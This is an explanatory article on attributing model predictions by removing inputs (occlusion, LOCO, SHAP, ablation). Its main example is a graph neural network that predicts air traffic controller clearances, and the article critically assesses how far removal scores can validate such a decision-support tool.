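# Attributing a model's predictions to individual inputs by removing them, and using this to validate safety-critical decision-support tools

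## What it means to attribute a prediction by removing inputs

Removal attribution measures how much a model's prediction depended on each part of its input. An analyst takes one part out, runs the model again on what remains and compares the two predictions. A large change means the prediction depended heavily on the missing part. Researchers have used the method, mostly under the older names "ablation" and "occlusion", on image classifiers, text-processing programs and models of road and air traffic.

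For this purpose, a trained model is a function that takes a description of a situation and returns a prediction. How it computes the prediction depends on a large number of adjustable values, called parameters, which a training procedure tunes until the outputs come close to the known answers for many past examples. The parameters stay fixed after training. A neural network has so many of them, acting through so many steps, that nobody can tell from them why one prediction was high and another low. Removal attribution avoids this problem because the analyst only has to run the model.

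A scenario is one complete input to a model. *Air Traffic Controller Task Demand via Graph Neural Networks* (Henderson, Gould and colleagues, 2025) uses a snapshot of all the aircraft in and around one sector of airspace to predict how many clearances (here, instructions to turn, climb, descend or change speed) the controller will issue in the next ten minutes. An entity is a part of the scenario that can be removed on its own. In the snapshot, each entity is an aircraft, including its altitude, speed and all other data recorded about it. In other fields, an entity might be a pedestrian, a sentence or a test result in a patient's file.

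### The leave-one-out score

Write *f* for the model, *x* for the full scenario and *x* without *i* for the same scenario with entity *i* gone. The leave-one-out score of entity *i* is

score(*i*) = *f*(*x*) − *f*(*x* without *i*).

The score has the same units as the model's output, so for the air traffic model it is a number of clearances. It is positive if the entity's presence raised the prediction and negative if it lowered the prediction.

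An invented scene contains three aircraft, A, B and C. A is heading south and climbing through the levels that B, heading north, is about to descend through. C is well clear of both and needs only a routine descent before it leaves the sector. The model predicts five clearances for the whole scene, and the analyst then runs it three more times.

| Aircraft present | Predicted clearances | Score of the missing aircraft |
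|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 5 | |
| B, C | 2 | A: 5 − 2 = 3 |
| A, C | 2 | B: 5 − 2 = 3 |
| A, B | 4 | C: 5 − 4 = 1 |

Each aircraft accounts for one routine clearance, and A and B cause two more because they are in each other's way. Removing either A or B eliminates both extra clearances, so they count in A's score and again in B's. The scores therefore add up to seven, although the model predicted only five clearances, and can't be read as shares of a total.

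The scores also differ from a prediction of which aircraft will receive instructions. Suppose controllers usually settle this sort of conflict by turning B. A model that predicts clearances for each aircraft would then predict three for B and one for A, and A would look harmless even though its removal score is as high as B's. One reason Henderson and colleagues give for removing aircraft is that the aircraft that gets the instructions may not be the source of the difficulty.

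### From grey squares to missing words

The reasoning behind attribution by removal is much older than neural networks. *Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) identifies it with John Stuart Mill's method of difference, which compares two cases that are alike in every circumstance but one.

The best-known early use on a neural network is in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013), where Zeiler and Fergus tested whether an image classifier was locating the object in a picture or relying on the surroundings. The classifier had the best published accuracy on a standard test, but one of its internal features responded to grass in the background. They covered part of a picture with a grey square, recorded the classifier's output, and repeated this with the square in other positions. *A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional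 Neural Networks* (2016) describes a systematic version in which the square moves in fixed steps from left to right and top to bottom, and the changes in output form a heat map of the image. In one of Zeiler and Fergus's pictures, a dog with a ball, covering the dog's face sharply reduced the probability of "pomeranian", and the classifier's best guess became "tennis ball" when the face was hidden and the ball was still visible. They concluded from such examples that the model did locate the objects. Their three example pictures show what the test can reveal, but they are rather weak evidence about the classifier in general.

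Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2016) next applied this approach to text in *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure*. They took networks that judge whether a film review is favourable, erased one word at a time and measured how the probability of the correct verdict changed. Erasing a word sometimes improved the prediction. In a very favourable review that began "the smartest bonehead comedy", the network did better without "bonehead", which is usually an insult but here was part of the praise. Li and colleagues saw such cases as a way to find the words that lead a model into error.

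Statisticians applied the same idea by dropping one variable, such as age, from a whole dataset. *Distribution-Free Predictive Inference For Regression*, discussed below, named this leave-one-covariate-out, or LOCO. For language models, *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) defines "input ablation" as the difference between a model's output on a text and its output when some words are removed, such as a hint at the answer to a multiple-choice question. Because the outputs may be sentences, which can't be subtracted, the difference is some measure of how far apart they are.

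### The choices behind a score

By 2020 there were enough of these methods to need sorting. Covert and colleagues found 26 that work by removing parts of the input, and showed that three choices are enough to specify any of them:

- how to remove a part, given that most models will not accept an incomplete input;
- which behaviour of the model to examine, such as its prediction or its error;
- how to summarise the resulting changes as a score for each part, or as a short list of the parts that matter most.

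The choices are independent, so any combination gives a possible method. The table shows three of the methods classified under this scheme, and the air traffic score, which also fits it. SHAP, a widely used explanation method, computes the Shapley value, which averages an entity's effect over all the orders in which the entities could be added.

| Method | Removal | Behaviour | Summary |
|---|---|---|---|
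| Grey square (occlusion) | Put a neutral value in its place | Prediction for one image | Remove one part at a time |
| LOCO | Train a new model without the variable | Error over a dataset | Remove one variable at a time |
| SHAP | Average over substitute values | Prediction for one input | Shapley value |
| Air traffic score | Delete the aircraft | Predicted clearances for one scenario | Remove one aircraft at a time |

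Let *v*(*S*) be the subset value, the model's output when only the entities in the set *S* are present. (If the behaviour of interest is the error, *v* measures that instead.) The leave-one-out score for entity *i* is then *v* of everything minus *v* of everything except *i*. Computing these scores for a scenario with twenty aircraft takes 21 runs, whereas testing every combination would take over a million. However, Covert and colleagues point out that a score from single removals neglects complex interactions among the parts. In the three-aircraft scene, the analyst never ran the model on A alone or B alone. Three unrelated aircraft could have produced the same scores, so the analyst cannot tell from the scores alone that A and B are in conflict.

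The choice of behaviour can even reverse a score's sign. Suppose the controller in that scene issued four clearances, so the model's prediction of five was one too high. Removing C lowers the prediction to four, which is correct. An analyst examining the prediction gives C a score of plus one. An analyst examining accuracy finds that removing C reduces the error by one, so C gets a negative score for making the model worse. Both calculations are correct and use the same runs. This is also why a negative score in Li and colleagues' film reviews means that a word misleads the model, while in the occlusion maps of *Grad-CAM* (2016), which track the score for a single class such as "tiger cat", it may only mean that the covered region showed something else. A removal score is almost impossible to interpret without knowing all three choices.

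### Other things that go by the name of ablation

*Detection Transformers Under the Knife* (2025) describes ablation studies in deep learning as a "widely used but broadly defined" category. In removal attribution, ablation means taking something out of the input while leaving the trained model unchanged. The term also commonly refers to two other procedures, which answer different questions.

One of them is retraining. In LOCO, as *Distribution-Free Predictive Inference For Regression* (2016) sets it out, the analyst fits a model to the data, deletes variable *j* from the data, and fits a second model to what is left. The quantity of interest is the extra error on a new case:

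Δ(*j*) = |*Y* − prediction of the model refitted without *j*| − |*Y* − prediction of the full model|,

where *Y* is the true answer. The second model has had the chance to learn its way around the gap, and this can change the result completely. Li and colleagues ran into it with word vectors, the lists of numbers (fifty per word, in their case) by which a network represents words. With one popular set of vectors, the thirty-first number dominated in almost every task they tried. When they removed it and retrained, the twenty-sixth became dominant. When they removed both and retrained, performance did not drop at all. So the original network leaned heavily on a number that the task did not require. Someone who has to decide about that particular network needs to know what it leans on, and retraining would have hidden it. LOCO also has no direct counterpart for a single aircraft, which turns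 up in a few snapshots and then leaves the sector for good.

The other procedure disables part of the network itself to learn how the network works. *On the Mechanistic Interpretability of Neural Networks for Causality in Bio-statistics* (2025) describes the usual method, which is to set the output of a neuron or a whole layer to zero during a run and measure how much performance suffers. One difficulty is what researchers call self-repair. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) explains that later components adjust when an earlier one is disabled, so the test understates what the disabled component did.

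A study can also disable parts of a network and retrain it. Zeiler and Fergus's paper does this in its "ablation study", which is separate from its grey-square experiment. They deleted layers from the network and trained each reduced version from scratch. The share of images the network got wrong on its first guess rose from 40.5% to 45.4% without two of the middle layers, to 44.8% without two of the last layers, and to 71.3% without all four. This helps someone designing a network, but it doesn't explain why the network labelled a given picture a pomeranian. One procedure also can't substitute for another. *Beyond receptive fields* (2026) reports a type of network in which switching a component off and retraining without it give results that differ by roughly a factor of ten. Readers who see the word "ablation" therefore have to check what was removed and whether the model was retrained.

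### What the model uses, what matters, and whether the tool is fit for use

A leave-one-out score is meant to show which inputs a model uses. The score is faithful if it shows this accurately, whether or not the model should be using those inputs.

Deleting aircraft A from a snapshot does not show what would have happened if A had never taken off. The controller may have turned aircraft B five minutes ago to keep it away from A, and B stays on that heading when the analyst deletes A. The score of three therefore does not mean that the controller would have issued three fewer clearances without A. Henderson and colleagues acknowledge that even a perfect forecast of the number of clearances would be an incomplete measure of how hard the work is, because a controller may resolve a complicated situation with a few well-designed clearances.

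Then there is the question that an organisation has to settle before it puts a model in front of its staff. A decision-support tool is software that informs a human operator who keeps the decision, and validation means checking before use that the tool does what its users need in the conditions they will meet. (Machine learning has a narrower use of the word. Henderson and colleagues set aside 3,363 scenarios "for validation" in each round of training, to pick the best version of the model's parameters. No controller's needs enter into that step.)

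An air traffic service or a hospital should care which inputs a model uses, because very different models can be equally accurate on thousands of past cases that played no part in training. For example, a crude model could count the aircraft and multiply by five thirds. For the three-aircraft scene it predicts five clearances, exactly as the other model did. Over an ordinary month the two might be hard to tell apart, because a busy sky has both more aircraft and more conflicts. Their predictions would differ on a quiet afternoon with two aircraft on converging paths, which is when a controller could use the warning. Removing aircraft distinguishes the models immediately, because the counting model gives every aircraft the same score, about 1.7, even the harmless aircraft C.

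Something similar happens in real results. On a week of held-out traffic, Henderson and colleagues' network, which uses the relations between aircraft, was off by 1.83 clearances on average. Two standard methods that consider each aircraft separately were off by 1.87 and 1.86. Nobody could tell from these figures whether a model was taking conflicts into account.

A model's past accuracy also may not carry over to new conditions. The data in this case come from one sector, in the daytime, over three months of 2019. A model that relies on some regularity of that summer's traffic will appear accurate until the routes change, and testing can't reveal the problem because the test data come from the same summer. Controllers also weren't using the tool in 2019. Once they begin to act on its predictions, its advice will partly determine the traffic it has to assess.

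Removal scores give an organisation something more specific to check. Controllers may have no firm opinion on whether a scene deserves a five or a six, but they can say with some confidence that C has nothing to do with the problem. If a faithful score shows that the prediction depends heavily on C, that is evidence of a fault, even if the prediction was correct. Dependence on the right aircraft is much weaker evidence that the tool works, because the model can still be too inaccurate to help, give its warning too late, or present it in a way that a busy controller misreads. Henderson and colleagues call attribution to individual aircraft "a robust method for validating" their tool's results, but if validation means showing that the tool is fit for use, attribution is not enough by itself. They do not claim that the tool is fit for use, and describe it as a research instrument that is not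 for operational deployment.

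## A worked case: which aircraft drive a predicted air traffic workload

Henderson and colleagues built their air traffic model in Project Bluebird, a partnership between the Alan Turing Institute, the University of Exeter and NATS, the UK's main provider of air traffic control. They wanted to estimate how much work a traffic situation will create for a controller, and how much of that work each aircraft accounts for. The historical records contain clearances but no measurements of workload, so the team trained the model to predict clearances. There is fairly good evidence that it does this, but much weaker evidence that the removal scores measure workload.

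### From radar tracks to a graph

London Middle Sector is a block of airspace between about 21,500 and 30,500 feet, above the busy zone where flights leave and approach London's airports. Most aircraft in it are climbing or descending. Southbound flights are usually climbing to cruising altitude, while northbound flights are descending towards the Midlands and westbound ones towards Bristol or Cardiff. The data cover July to September 2019 and combine radar tracks, flight plans, handover agreements between neighbouring sectors and controllers' clearances. They contain 46,570 flights and 116,614 clearances, or about two and a half per flight.

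The team took a snapshot every three minutes between 05:30 and 18:30. They excluded other hours, when a single controller often ran this sector and another one together. Each snapshot also includes aircraft that are about to enter the sector or have just left it, since the controller will be aware of them. The model predicts the number of clearances given to aircraft in the snapshot, not to those that arrive later.

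The model receives each snapshot as a graph, in which each aircraft is a point (node) and lines (edges) join some pairs of aircraft. The data for each aircraft include its position, speed, climb rate, engine type, the side on which it will leave the sector, and whether it is in radio contact with the sector's controllers. An edge joins two aircraft if their ranges of flight levels overlap. A flight level is an altitude in hundreds of feet, and an aircraft's range spans its current level, the level the controller has cleared it to, and the level at which it must leave the sector. An aircraft at level 300 that has to leave at 220 therefore shares an edge with one climbing from 230 to 290, even if they are at opposite ends of the sector. Each edge carries two numbers, the distance between the aircraft and the speed at which they are closing.

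This rule joins many aircraft that don't affect each other. In *Graph-based Complexity Forecasts in UK En Route Airspace Using Relevant Aircraft Interactions*, Henderson, De Ath and Pepper (2026) tried to pick out the pairs in the same sector that a controller has to watch. They started from another group's filter, whose only vertical criterion was a similar overlap of levels, and found that the criterion had "little discriminative effect" where most flights climb or descend through a wide range. In one of their examples, the original filter flagged two aircraft on crossing routes that were 6,700 feet apart vertically and moving further apart. An edge in the 2025 model therefore means only that two aircraft might get in each other's way, and the network has to learn which pairs do.

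### From the graph to a prediction

A graph neural network starts with a list of numbers for each node and updates it by mixing in information from the nodes that share an edge with it. The network here does this twice, using graph attention layers. These calculate a weight for each neighbour, so one aircraft can contribute a lot to the update and another almost nothing. After two rounds, the numbers for an aircraft also reflect its neighbours' neighbours, so removing one aircraft can change the prediction for another even if the two share no edge.

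The network then produces two outputs, a total for the scenario and a count for each aircraft, and is trained on both together. Because controllers can resolve the same situation with different numbers of clearances, the network predicts the 10th percentile, median and 90th percentile of each output. For the 90th percentile, training penalizes a prediction that is too low nine times as heavily as one that is too high by the same amount, which pushes the prediction up until the true count exceeds it only one time in ten. After training, Henderson and colleagues use only the median.

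Very busy scenarios are rare, so a network trained on them only as often as they occur might learn little about them. The team therefore drew equal numbers of training examples from four bands of clearance counts, so that the busiest tenth of scenarios supplied about a quarter of the examples. They trained five versions of the network on different divisions of the data and averaged their predictions.

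### How accurate the predictions are

The team set aside the week of 11 to 17 August for the final test. The paper puts the size of this set at 1,550 scenarios where it describes the data and 2,279 where it describes the evaluation, and does not explain the difference. The larger figure does not fit the described sampling, because one snapshot every three minutes from 05:30 to 18:30 gives at most 1,827 in a week.

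| Method | Mean absolute error (clearances) |
|---|---|
| Minimum-clearance rule | 3.44 |
| Random forest | 1.87 |
| XGBoost | 1.86 |
| Graph network | 1.83 |

The mean absolute error is the average size of the prediction errors, whether too high or too low. The minimum-clearance rule counts one clearance for every aircraft that is neither at its exit level nor cleared to it, as if no other traffic were in the way. Random forest and XGBoost are standard methods that combine many decision trees. Here they predict each aircraft's clearances from its own data alone.

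The network easily beats the rule, but its lead over the tree methods is tiny. Henderson and colleagues report p-values of 0.04 and 0.05 for that lead, from a test that treats the scenarios as independent. But two consecutive snapshots contain mostly the same aircraft, and they share seven of the ten minutes over which clearances are counted. Henderson, De Ath and Pepper dealt with this in their later study by resampling the day in 15-minute blocks. A similar correction to the 2025 comparison could well make the lead statistically insignificant.

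The network looks better on busy scenarios. When controllers issued twelve or more clearances, its predictions were typically too low by 2.0, compared with 3.9 for the random forest and 3.6 for XGBoost. Between six and eleven clearances, it did slightly worse than both. Its advantage in the busiest scenarios matters because a tool for assessing workload should be accurate there. But Henderson and colleagues attribute this advantage to the extra busy examples in training, which they describe only for the network. If they are right, the tree methods might do as well with the same mix of examples, and the advantage isn't evidence that the network has learned how aircraft interact.

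### Removing one aircraft at a time

To score an aircraft, Henderson and colleagues delete its node, and with it every edge that leads there, and run the network again. The result is the leave-one-out score, φ(*i*) = *C*(*G*) − *C*(*G* without *i*), where *C*(*G*) is the predicted total for scenario *G*. The score mixes the clearances that the aircraft itself will need with those that it causes other aircraft to need. To separate them, suppose for a moment that the total is simply the sum of the predictions for individual aircraft, and write *c*(*j*, *G*) for the prediction for aircraft *j* in scenario *G*. Then

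φ(*i*) = *c*(*i*, *G*) + Σ [*c*(*j*, *G*) − *c*(*j*, *G* without *i*)],

where the sum runs over all the other aircraft. The term before the sum is the aircraft's own demand, and the sum is its effect on the others. In the invented three-aircraft scene, where A and B are in conflict and the controller would turn B, the split looks like this:

| Aircraft | Own demand | Effect on the others | Score |
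|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| B | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| C | 1 | 0 | 1 |

A and B have the same score for opposite reasons. B receives most of the instructions, and A causes two of them. An instructor explaining the scene to a trainee would need to know this, but the score alone doesn't show it.

The real network complicates the split, because its total is a separate output and need not equal the sum over the aircraft. Write *r*(*G*) for the gap, *C*(*G*) minus that sum. The score then has a third part:

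φ(*i*) = own demand + effect on the others + [*r*(*G*) − *r*(*G* without *i*)].

Better training would not remove the gap, because both outputs are medians, and the median of a total need not equal the sum of the individual medians. If each of ten aircraft independently has a 40% chance of needing one clearance, the median for each aircraft is zero, but the median for the total is four. A network that predicted all eleven medians exactly would still have a gap of four.

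Every run produces both outputs, so an analyst could calculate all three parts without extra runs. Henderson and colleagues report only the combined score, which does not separate out the effect on other aircraft, the main reason to remove aircraft at all. Removing an aircraft from the random forest's input would lower the total only by that aircraft's own predicted clearances, so the score would just repeat the prediction for that aircraft. The network's scores are more informative only if the effects on other aircraft are substantial and correspond to something in the traffic.

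### Why deleting the edges hurts so much

Henderson and colleagues do have evidence that the trained network uses the surrounding traffic. They took the best of their five versions, shuffled one kind of data at a time across its test scenarios, and measured how much worse the predictions became. Position, radio contact, direction and remaining climb or descent mattered most. The distances and closing speeds on the edges between aircraft mattered little, although the network can largely compute these from the positions and speeds. Joining aircraft at random increased the error more than shuffling any single feature did, and deleting all the edges also made the predictions much worse. They concluded that the context of the surrounding aircraft was crucial to the network's accuracy.

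Yet the tree methods, which get no information about the surrounding aircraft, come within 0.04 clearances of the network. These results are compatible because deleting the edges shows what the trained network depends on, which can be more than the task requires, as Li and colleagues found with word vectors.

A small invented network shows how large the difference can be. Suppose every aircraft needs exactly one clearance regardless of the others, and every aircraft in the training data has three neighbours. The network's prediction for an aircraft is a weight *a* for the aircraft itself plus a weight *b* for each neighbour. Any weights with *a* + 3*b* = 1 give perfect predictions, including *a* = 1 and *b* = 0, which ignores the neighbours. Networks are usually trained by gradient descent, which changes the weights in small steps to reduce the error. *Graph Neural Networks Use Graphs When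 They Shouldn't* (Bechler-Speicher, Amos and colleagues, 2023) proves for a simple classifier that when every node has *r* neighbours, gradient descent makes the neighbour weight *r* times the node's own weight. The same ratio holds here if the weights start at zero, so training gives *a* = 0.1 and *b* = 0.3. For ten aircraft, this network correctly predicts ten clearances, but it predicts only one when the edges are removed. A network trained without edges would have learned *a* = 1 and predicted ten.

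So a network can depend almost completely on its edges even when aircraft do not interact. Bechler-Speicher and colleagues also found real tasks on which edges reduce accuracy. On a dataset of enzymes, a model with the same type of attention layer as the air traffic network classified 59.9% of the examples correctly, compared with 64.2% for a model without edges. On another chemical dataset, edges raised accuracy from 72.8% to 80.4%. *Position* (2025), a critique of how researchers test graph networks, describes a similar result on molecules. In five of nine experiments, training on a fixed pattern of connections unrelated to the molecule matched or beat training on its real structure.

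None of this shows that the air traffic network's edges are useless. The comparison with the tree methods can't show whether the edges help either, because those methods differ from the network in more than the missing edges. Bechler-Speicher and colleagues recommend always training the same kind of model on graphs without edges too, but Henderson and colleagues report no such test. If such a network, trained with the same extra busy examples, also came out at about 1.83, the edges would be adding very little to the accuracy.

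The invented network also shows how this problem can affect removal scores. Removing one of its ten aircraft lowers the predicted total by 1.9. The aircraft's own clearance accounts for 1, and the prediction for each of its three neighbours falls by 0.3 because it has one fewer neighbour. The split would attribute to the aircraft an effect of 0.9 on the others, although no aircraft in this example affects any other. The air traffic network averages over neighbours instead of adding them up, so the size of any such error would be different, but a score can still be perfectly faithful to the network and reflect interactions that do not occur in the traffic.

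### Whether the scores measure workload

No agreed measure of workload exists to check the scores against, so Henderson and colleagues add up the scores in each scenario and compare the sum with two existing approaches.

One of these is the Traffic Load Prediction Device, which UK control centres already use. According to ATC Network's *NATS selects Altran Praxis to support major air traffic control system*, it dates from 1993 and forecasts traffic up to four hours ahead, so that supervisors can reassign staff before a controller becomes overloaded. It shows an aircraft count and a complexity figure, which is a weighted sum of quantities such as the number of climbing aircraft, with fixed additions for flights on routes that experts consider troublesome. Henderson, De Ath and Pepper note that industry-standard models of this kind assume aircraft will follow their filed routes, and overestimate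 complexity when traffic is light but several flights are on the troublesome routes.

The other approach comes from Isufaj, Koca and Piera (2021), in *Spatiotemporal Graph Indicators for Air Traffic Complexity Analysis*. They also treat aircraft as a graph, but join only those that are close together, with a weight that rises to one at the minimum safe distance of 5 nautical miles horizontally and 1,000 feet vertically. From this graph they calculate four indicators:

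- edge density, the total weight of the edges divided by the number of possible pairs;
- strength, the total weight of an aircraft's edges;
- the clustering coefficient, which is high when an aircraft's neighbours are also close to each other;
- nearest neighbour degree, the number of neighbours that an aircraft's own neighbours have, with closer ones counting for more.

Averaging the last three over all aircraft gives figures for the whole sector. Henderson and colleagues report how strongly each measure correlates with the number of clearances that controllers issued and with the number of aircraft:

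| Measure | Correlation with clearances | Correlation with aircraft count |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of removal scores | 0.91 | 0.74 |
| Traffic Load Prediction Device, complexity | 0.76 | 0.94 |
| Edge density | 0.04 | 0.42 |
| Strength | 0.51 | 0.80 |
| Clustering coefficient | 0.31 | 0.61 |
| Nearest neighbour degree | 0.56 | 0.82 |

Only the removal scores follow the clearances more closely than the aircraft count does. Henderson and colleagues infer that their measure is more sensitive to interactions and "appears to be a more reliable estimator" of the demands on the controller.

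The figures don't support this. The network's training consisted of learning to predict clearances, and nobody designed the other measures to do that. One would expect it to win this comparison even if clearances were a poor guide to workload. Henderson and colleagues turned to removal precisely because they considered the number of clearances an incomplete measure, and agreement with that number can't show that removal has made up for what it misses. In fact, the closer the correlation gets to 1, the less the sum can add to a plain count of clearances. A more useful comparison would be with the network's ordinary prediction of the total. If that correlates with clearances just as well, then removing aircraft has added nothing to the estimate for the whole sector. (The sum also counts some interactions more than once, as it did in the three-aircraft scene.)

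A weak correlation with the aircraft count does not in itself make an indicator better, since a random number would have no correlation with the count. Isufaj and colleagues found that edge density, one of their indicators, had a correlation of only 0.39 with the number of aircraft across 178 European sectors. They took this as further evidence that counting aircraft does not account well for complexity. That may be true, but showing it would require an independent measure of complexity.

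The evidence for the individual aircraft scores comes from three snapshots of one four-hour period in the reserved week. In the quietest, at about 10:40, four aircraft were in contact with the controller, who issued five clearances over the next ten minutes. The scores were low except for one flight that still had to cross the whole sector. Just after 12:00, seven aircraft were in contact and two more were about to enter, and 26 clearances followed. The highest scores went to aircraft that had just arrived or were heading for the middle of the sector at overlapping levels. At about 12:25, the sum of the scores peaked while the Traffic Load Prediction Device showed roughly average complexity. The controller issued 18 clearances, which suggests that the scores indicated workload better than the device did on that occasion. The highest scores went to four recent arrivals that had to climb or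 descend through the middle of the sector.

Henderson and colleagues' explanations for these scores are plausible, but a model that considered each aircraft alone could have produced much the same ranking. An aircraft that has just entered and still has to change level will usually need several clearances of its own, and one that has already moved to the next controller's frequency will need none. The snapshots would be better evidence about interactions if they included an aircraft that demands little itself but scores high because of its effect on others, ideally one that a controller had picked out beforehand. The discussion of the snapshots compares the indicators only as sector averages, although strength also gives a figure for each aircraft and could have provided a second ranking to compare with these scores.

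The claim that attribution is "a robust method for validating" the tool's results goes beyond the evidence. Readers can check the snapshots for absurd scores, and none of the aircraft discussed has one. This check is useful but informal, and it covers only three scenes, which the researchers chose themselves. They acknowledge that this part of their evaluation is qualitative and propose asking controllers to label the relevant aircraft, which the 2026 study later did for a different algorithm. They suggest using the 2025 model to train controllers and help redesign airspace, where people have time to question a strange score, rather than deploying it in operations.

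### Reading influence from attention instead

Another way to estimate an aircraft's influence, without removing any aircraft, is to look at the attention weights inside a network. *Multi-Agent Inverted Transformer for Flight Trajectory Prediction* (2025) presents a network that predicts the paths of several aircraft together and gives each aircraft one weight, which is much easier to display to a controller than many. An earlier model of this kind calculated attention for every point along a flight path, so a single aircraft could have many different weights.

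*Probabilistic Multi-Agent Aircraft Landing Time Prediction* (2025) uses such weights to interpret predictions of when aircraft will land. In one example, the paper suggests that the prediction for flight KAL690 may take into account that controllers could delay another aircraft, ABL748, by sending it on a longer path. The paper describes the weights as a potentially valuable tool for controllers but says that "more extensive validation is necessary".

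Attention weights come from a single run, and the network never has to process a scene with an aircraft missing, but they are harder to interpret than removal scores. A weight shows how much of one aircraft's information a layer mixes into another's, and later layers may amplify or discard that information. In standard attention, the weights given to all the sources also add up to one, so an aircraft can have a large weight merely because there is little else nearby. A removal score is measured in clearances, and its sign shows whether the aircraft raised or lowered the prediction.

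The air traffic network also has attention layers, so Henderson and colleagues could have used its attention weights, but they removed aircraft instead for the workload scores. Removal could also test the interpretation of the landing-time example. If removing ABL748 barely changes the predicted landing time of KAL690, a high attention weight between them is poor evidence that ABL748 influenced that prediction.

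## Choosing what to remove and which output to measure

Henderson and colleagues removed whole aircraft and measured the change in the predicted total. They could also have removed pairs of aircraft or single items of data, and measured the prediction's error or uncertainty. These choices change the scores even though the model stays the same. An analyst should make these choices before the first run, because someone who tries several versions and reports only one can often find a version that supports the conclusion they wanted.

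### The unit of removal

In the invented three-aircraft scene, A and B each score 3 on their own. If the analyst removes both, only C is left and the model predicts one clearance, so the pair scores 5 − 1 = 4. The two single scores add up to 6. The excess of 2 is the interaction between A and B, the clearances that arise only when both are present:

interaction(A, B) = *v*(A, B, C) − *v*(B, C) − *v*(A, C) + *v*(C) = 5 − 2 − 2 + 1 = 2.

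One extra run, with both aircraft removed, reveals the conflict. Testing every pair among twenty aircraft takes 190 extra runs, which is still practical. Removing larger groups helps answer broader questions, such as how much of the predicted work comes from aircraft that have not yet entered the sector. But a group's score can be close to zero because one member raises the prediction and another lowers it.

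In a graph model, the analyst can also try to measure the interaction more directly by deleting the edge between A and B while keeping both aircraft. However, in Henderson and colleagues' network, information about A can still reach B through a third aircraft that shares an edge with both.

Attributes are smaller units, and they can give a very different picture of the same model. Sadric, Pütz and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Explanations of Graph Neural Networks for Dynamic Stability Assessment*, studied a network that gives each node of a power grid a probability that the grid will stay within its operating limits after a fault. They used integrated gradients, a method explained below, to measure the influence on each prediction. When they divided the influence among attributes, most of it came from whether the node was a load, which consumes power, or an inverter, which feeds in power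 from sources such as wind and solar. The amounts of power at each node contributed very little. When they divided the influence by distance from the node instead, a typical node's own data accounted for about 45% of it. For the most stable inverters and the least stable loads, the immediate neighbours mattered more than the node itself. Depending on the unit, an engineer could therefore correctly conclude that the model relies on node type or that it relies on the neighbourhood.

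Even the way a dataset records an attribute affects its score. Hwang, Bell and colleagues (2025), in *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation*, explained a model that predicts whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. For one person, age was the most important input. When they grouped ages into 12 ranges, without changing the model, age fell to fifth. SHAP compares a person's data with other people's, and an unusual age looks ordinary once it is grouped into a broad range. Merging White and Black people, or White and Asian people, into one category could bring the importance of race close to zero. Hwang and colleagues warn that a lender could use such choices to hide a model's reliance on age or race.

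The opposite problem arises when a dataset records one fact in several inputs. Some medical records have one column for "smoker" and another for "non-smoker". If an analyst removes one column at a time, the remaining one still provides the same information, so both may score zero. The analyst has to remove them together to measure the effect of smoking status on the prediction.

### Updating the rest of the scene

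Many models also receive quantities computed from the scene, such as the number of vehicles or the distance to the nearest one. The analyst has to recompute these after each removal. Otherwise, a model might receive a list of two vehicles and a count of three, and its output might reflect the contradiction.

When a model averages its inputs, removing one should also reduce the number it divides by. Suppose a driving model averages the information from a car's two neighbours, which contribute 4 and 2, to get 3. Removing the second neighbour should raise the average to 4. If the analyst sets its contribution to zero but still divides by two, the average falls to 2.

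Henderson and colleagues' network avoids most of this trouble, because deleting an aircraft and its edges leaves the other data correct. In Sadric and colleagues' power grids, however, each node's data include sums over the lines that meet there, so anyone who removes a line must also update the nodes at both ends.

### Static removal and re-simulation

These updates correct the description of the scene but don't change how the other aircraft or vehicles behave. In static removal, the others stay where they were. In re-simulation, the analyst removes the entity at an earlier time and lets the others react to its absence.

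Deleting an aircraft from the snapshot can give a different score from simulating the traffic without it. Suppose again that the controller has already turned B to keep it away from A. The model now predicts four clearances: a routine one for each of the three aircraft, and one to put B back on its route. Deleting A from the snapshot lowers the prediction to three, because B is still off its route, so A scores 1. If the analyst goes back to a time before the turn and simulates the traffic without A, B never leaves its route. The model then predicts two clearances, so A scores 2.

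Static removal shows how much the prediction depended on A's data, while re-simulation estimates how the situation would have developed without A. Re-simulation requires assumptions about how everyone else would behave, including, in this case, a simulated controller, so an odd result may come from the simulator rather than the model under test.

Researchers have used re-simulation mainly to explain driving. *Integrating Counterfactual Simulations with Language Models for Explaining Multi-Agent Behaviour* (Gyevnár, Lucas and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which a language model answers questions about a vehicle's behaviour by querying a driving simulator. A "remove" query deletes another vehicle from the start of the simulation, and the remaining vehicles then drive using their own planning programs. Across ten scenarios, the system's explanations scored higher for correctness than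 the baselines did, though another language model did the scoring. *A Human-Centric Method for Generating Causal Explanations in Natural Language* (2022) suggests a related check, which reruns a vehicle's planner with each of the other vehicles removed to see whether the vehicle's actions change. In *Simulation-Based Counterfactual Causal Discovery on Real World Driver Behaviour*, Howard and Kunze (2023) used simulated alternatives to look for causal links between drivers in 3,396 scenes from real traffic, where they could not have removed a car to see how the others would react.

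When re-simulation is slow, static removal can help choose what to simulate. Sadric and colleagues took 150 test grids, removed one transmission line at a time and ran their network again, looking for removals that would help the least stable node. (Removing a line can sometimes stabilise a grid, for example by keeping a disturbance from spreading.) The best removal raised that node's predicted stability by about 45% on average. Only a full simulation can confirm such a gain, and it takes several hours per grid, whereas the network takes seconds, so they offer the results as candidates for simulation. The 45% is probably too high, because choosing the largest of many predicted gains favours lines whose benefit the network overestimates.

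An analyst validating a model should usually start with static removal, since the aim is to find out what the model uses. Some practical decisions need re-simulation, however. For example, a planner who wants to move a route needs to know how the traffic would behave without the flights on it, and deleting those flights from old snapshots doesn't show that.

### The prediction, its error or the whole distribution

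The simplest quantity to measure is the prediction itself. An analyst can measure it while the tool is running, because this doesn't require knowing the true outcome.

Measuring the error requires the true outcome, so it works only on past cases. It can also miss a large effect on the prediction. Suppose a controller issued four clearances, and removing an aircraft changes the prediction from five to three. Both predictions are off by one, so the aircraft scores zero.

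In a single scenario, an error score can also depend on luck. Suppose a model predicts whether a car will brake or continue as a pedestrian stands at the kerb. It gives each outcome a probability of 0.5, but with the pedestrian removed it gives 0.1 to braking and 0.9 to continuing. A common measure of error is the negative log-likelihood, −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to what happened. It is zero when *p* = 1 and grows as *p* falls.

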